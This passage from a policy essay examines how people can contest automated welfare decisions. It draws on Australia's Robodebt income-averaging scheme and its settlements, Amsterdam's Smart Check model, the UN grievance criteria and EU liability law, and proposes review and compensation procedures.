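Outsiders need counts as well as percentages. Each year the office should publish how many claims the model flagged, how many flags reviewers cleared, and how many people it penalised. It should also publish the results of planted tests with their intervals, the typical review time, the number of appeals and how many succeeded, and the same figures by group where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy. Publishing these figures would not show fraudsters how to avoid a flag. Every figure needs a date and a model version, or people may keep citing it for years after the system has changed, as they have with VioGén's 95 percent.

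The office should publish its limits beforehand, and later publish any decision to retrain, redesign or stop, along with the results that led to it. Amsterdam's record on publication is mixed. The city gave journalists several versions of its Smart Check model and ran their tests on applicants' data that privacy law did not allow it to release. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement as a model for other audits, though the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The Dutch Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that it selects applications better than staff and treats groups more equally. The entry omits the pilot results that contradicted both claims.

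## Contesting decisions and repairing the harm

However well an office tests its reviewers, they will miss some wrong decisions, and the people affected will then have to get those decisions changed. The woman refused housing benefit over unexplained "inconsistencies" would first have to find out what to argue against. Hundreds of thousands of Australians faced the same difficulty when their government demanded money from them without a legal basis.

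### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. From July 2015, the Department of Human Services spread those figures evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported, much as Michigan had done with quarterly wages. A student who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have hidden $500 in every fortnight of her claim. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.)

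The department had matched tax and benefit records for years, but staff used to investigate before raising a debt. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk (Glenn, 2017, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*). The department planned 783,000 automated interventions for 2016–17. Part of the saving came from no longer asking employers for pay records. Recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and the system filled any gaps with averages.

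The burden of proof had therefore moved from the department to the recipient. Yet the department had the power to demand the documents itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, a Senate committee heard that debts often shrank once a specialist looked at them. One man's debt fell from $3,000 to $50, and a pensioner's from $7,000 to nothing. Others paid money they did not believe they owed, because challenging the debt was too stressful or they thought the government wouldn't make a mistake.

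In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the ruling that approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It kept using income averaging until November 2019, despite legal advice against the practice and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it.

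The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, reported that government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, almost three years before it ended. By then it had caused severe hardship, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

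### What a workable challenge requires

A person contesting an automated decision needs six things, and the lack of any one can defeat her.

A person contesting a decision first needs notice that software played a part in it. Otherwise they may assume that a clerk found something in their file, and argue about the wrong thing. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants states to notify people both before using a system and when it affects someone's rights. The notice also has to be usable. Glenn found that Robodebt's early letters left out the telephone number of the team handling the debts.

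The woman next needs to know the specific reasons for the decision so that she can answer them. Otherwise, she might send the city three years of bank statements and still fail to address the one entry that mattered.

If a decision is based on an undeclared wage in March, the person contesting it needs to see the record of that wage and know who supplied it. If the office can get the evidence more easily than she can, it should do so. Without access to the data, people are in the same position as Robodebt's recipients, trying to disprove a figure when they no longer have the documents they need.

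The office should also suspend the penalty until it has decided the challenge. Someone whose income has stopped may lose her home before she wins her case, or give up because she can't afford to wait. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery. Suspension does not help a new applicant, who has no payment to keep, so she would need a quick decision or a provisional payment.

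When someone contests an automated decision, a person has to decide the case again from the evidence, without being bound by the first output. If that person only checks whether the clerk followed the procedure, or runs the same calculation, the mistake will remain. For example, an official who recalculated a debt from Australia's Robodebt scheme by averaging income would have arrived at the same amount.

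Finally, she needs to be able to appeal to a court or tribunal outside the office that can order a different result. An internal reviewer can correct a wrong wage but will rarely declare the office's whole method unlawful.

### Principle 31 and complaints procedures

Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles sets criteria for judging grievance procedures outside the courts. The first seven apply to these procedures whoever runs them, and the last applies to those that an organisation runs for people affected by its own activities. The right-hand column shows how each criterion applies to the benefit office.

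| Criterion | What it means | What the benefit office would need |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the procedure, and someone answers for its fairness | Reviewers who do not report to the manager of the fraud model |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help with obstacles | A telephone line, interpreters and face-to-face help as well as a website |
| Predictable | The stages, timescales and possible outcomes are clear | A date for the decision and a list of what the reviewer can order |
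| Equitable | People have fair access to information and advice | The data behind the flag and free independent advice |
| Transparent | The parties hear about progress, and the public can see how the procedure performs | Updates to the claimant and yearly figures on outcomes |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | Repayment that does not depend on a promise of silence |
| Source of continuous learning | Complaints lead to fewer future harms | A search for other claims with the same fault |
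| Based on dialogue | The organisation consults its users and seeks agreed solutions | Claimants who help to design and assess the procedure |

Robodebt's online portal would have failed most of these tests. It was not accessible to people who had no computer or did not understand that leaving a box empty would lead to averaging, even though it was available at any hour. According to García Salamanca, the UN human rights office found that existing grievance procedures for AI often depend on non-binding processes, with limited transparency and trade secrets obstructing redress. A procedure that can only recommend a refund may formally pass several of the tests and still leave the claimant without her money.

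### Correcting cases that nobody appealed

A good appeal process can still leave most of the harm uncorrected. In the earlier example of a million claims, the weaker team of reviewers left 34,650 honest people with a penalty. If 5 percent of them appeal and 80 percent of those win, the office corrects 1,386 decisions and leaves 33,264 wrong ones in place. A manager might take the small number of successful appeals as a good sign.

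Robodebt produced similarly few formal complaints. The Ombudsman's office recorded 241 complaints about the automated debts between November 2016 and January 2017, when the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, or roughly 260,000 over the three months. Not every letter led to a debt, and many people complained elsewhere, but the rate of about one complaint per thousand letters was a poor guide to how many debts were wrong.

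Winning an appeal also helped only the person who brought it. When a tribunal rejected averaging in one case, the department could cancel that debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission recommended that officials identify tribunal rulings with wider legal significance and report them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish those rulings.

An office that discovers a shared fault should reopen every case with the same cause, without waiting for people to apply. It can do this only if its logs record which data, rule and model version produced each decision. Reopening cases may also reveal mistakes in people's favour. Australia, for example, had unlawfully used another method of spreading earnings across fortnights, called income apportionment. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that officials checked an internal sample of those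 debts and found they had overcharged 64 percent of people and undercharged 29 percent. If an office demanded more money from the undercharged people, others would have good reason to fear a review.

When an office refuses to reopen cases, people can sue as a group. This spreads the cost and brings the method itself before a judge, but they need lawyers willing to take the risk. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia's first Robodebt settlement ruling, the judge doubted that anyone could have brought the case if the law firm had required a guaranteed fee.

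Associations can complain on behalf of people who are afraid to come forward or don't know that others have the same problem. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise non-profit bodies to act for them. The complaint that led to Uber's fine came from a human rights group.

Regulators can inspect a system before anyone complains, but they need accurate information. In April 2017, Glenn accepted that the automated debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, reports that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Royal Commission recommended stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information and a legal duty on officials to assist. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability.

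### What Australia paid back

Six recipients began a group action in November 2019. The government then promised to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected, and Morrison apologised in June 2020. In June 2021, the court approved the first settlement, which added $112 million. After $8.4 million in legal costs, that left an average of about $260 for each of the 394,000 people who qualified. The court also declared that debts based solely on averaging were invalid.

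About 202,000 other members of the group received nothing and lost the right to bring similar claims. The department had calculated their debts from payslips and other evidence the members had supplied, and the judge thought they would probably have lost at trial. Group actions can therefore end the claims of people who never chose to sue.

The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents about what officials had known, and two members of the group applied to appeal against the first settlement. The parties agreed on a second settlement in 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more. This includes $475 million in compensation, of which $35 million goes to the company that funded the appeal. People who lost money can take a fixed payment of $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid,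 can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 available for psychiatric illness. Bereaved partners and relatives can also claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt contributed to the death.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028, so the people with the most serious injuries will wait longest. Some will be paid more than ten years after the demand for repayment. Interim payments would have reduced that delay.

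Eligible people also had to register, which the first settlement did not require. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered. Many people entitled to compensation have probably missed out, although the comparison with the earlier 394,000 is rough because the two settlements cover somewhat different groups. Any leftover compensation returns to the government.

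### Who answers for the decision

If the woman who was refused housing benefit sues, the city may blame its clerk, the clerk may blame the system's flag, and the developer may say that its contract made the city responsible for checking flags. The clerk is the easiest to blame because the clerk's name is on the file.

The clerk would then be a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a system fails and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-panel light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because the light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel had misled them.

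Robodebt had mostly removed the reviewer who might have been blamed for a wrong debt. Some of the blame fell on recipients instead, because the department could say they had failed to supply payslips.

A fairer rule would make the city answer to the woman first, because it made the decision and she has no contract with the developer. The city could then recover its costs from the developer if the software was faulty. This works only if the developer has not used the contract to pass on its liability, the problem that the Joint Committee on Human Rights identified in Britain. The clerk should answer personally only for failures they had the information, time and authority to avoid, such as inventing evidence, and whoever allowed only two minutes per file should answer for that limit.

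Separating compensation from personal blame also helps people get their money sooner. Robodebt's victims had a strong claim to refunds, whoever was at fault, because the government had no right to the money it took. Compensation for distress was much harder to get. The judge in 2021 doubted that the government owed recipients a duty of care, and saw little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The second settlement rested partly on a claim of *misfeasance in public office*, which requires proof that an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the illegality and the likely harm. Beach thought it would be easy to hold the government liable for its officials' acts, but harder to prove their state of mind.

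The anti-corruption commission examined more than 40 witnesses and found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Even so, it had too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. Most people harmed by an algorithm will not have a royal commission to collect evidence for them.

### Proposals on liability and proof

The UN Working Group recommends that businesses and public authorities, rather than victims, carry the burden of proof for AI-related harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a narrower measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

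The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. The woman could not use it to recover her housing benefit or to claim for discrimination alone.

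Article 82 of the GDPR is more useful to her because it allows compensation for financial loss and distress. An organisation that has broken the regulation is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. She would still have to show that the organisation broke the regulation and that this caused her loss or distress. The AI Act creates no separate right to compensation.

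The main argument against shifting the burden of proof is that organisations might pay for harm they did not cause, and give up useful systems to avoid that risk. A limited presumption would address much of this concern. For example, if an office cannot produce the log of a decision, a court could presume that the machine's output determined the decision, and the office could rebut this with other evidence. The risk created by missing records would then fall on the office, which chose whether to keep them.

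### The cost of reviewing everything

Generous review rights are expensive. To correct the debts from income apportionment, Australia assigned 150 public servants at $117,400 each, or about $17.6 million a year. People lodged 531 appeals in a year, but over one five-month period the government finalised only 83 cases. Delay can also cause harm, since a claimant with a simple and urgent case may wait behind hundreds of complicated ones. Suspending penalties also gives people who owe money a reason to appeal just to gain time.

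Having to wait a few weeks for a review is a smaller problem than it seems, because the department that ran Robodebt accepted much slower repayment. Its head told senators that people could repay as little as $5 a week, and at that rate a $2,000 debt takes almost eight years to repay.

Failing to review decisions is also expensive. The New Daily reports that Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money the government had no right to collect. But the settlements alone cost about $660 million, not counting the inquiries or the work of identifying who was owed a refund.

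An office can reduce its review workload by ranking challenges by severity. Suppose it receives 6,000 a year. Three-hour reviews of them all would take 18,000 hours, or nearly 14 full-time reviewers at the 1,320 hours a year assumed for the review desk. If 500 people risk losing their home or their whole income, the office could give each of them three hours and decide within a week. It could spend an hour on each of 2,000 disputes about fraud or large debts, and 15 minutes on each of the remaining 3,500. The total would fall to 4,375 hours, which four reviewers could manage.

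People must be able to move up the ranking, because the office may not know that a $90 deduction will leave someone without medicine. A person should also check the cases ranked lowest, especially if software does the sorting. Small errors can affect the most people, so the office should group challenges by cause before ranking them. If 800 of the 3,500 minor disputes come from the same faulty payroll file, the office can correct them together, along with the cases of people who never complained.
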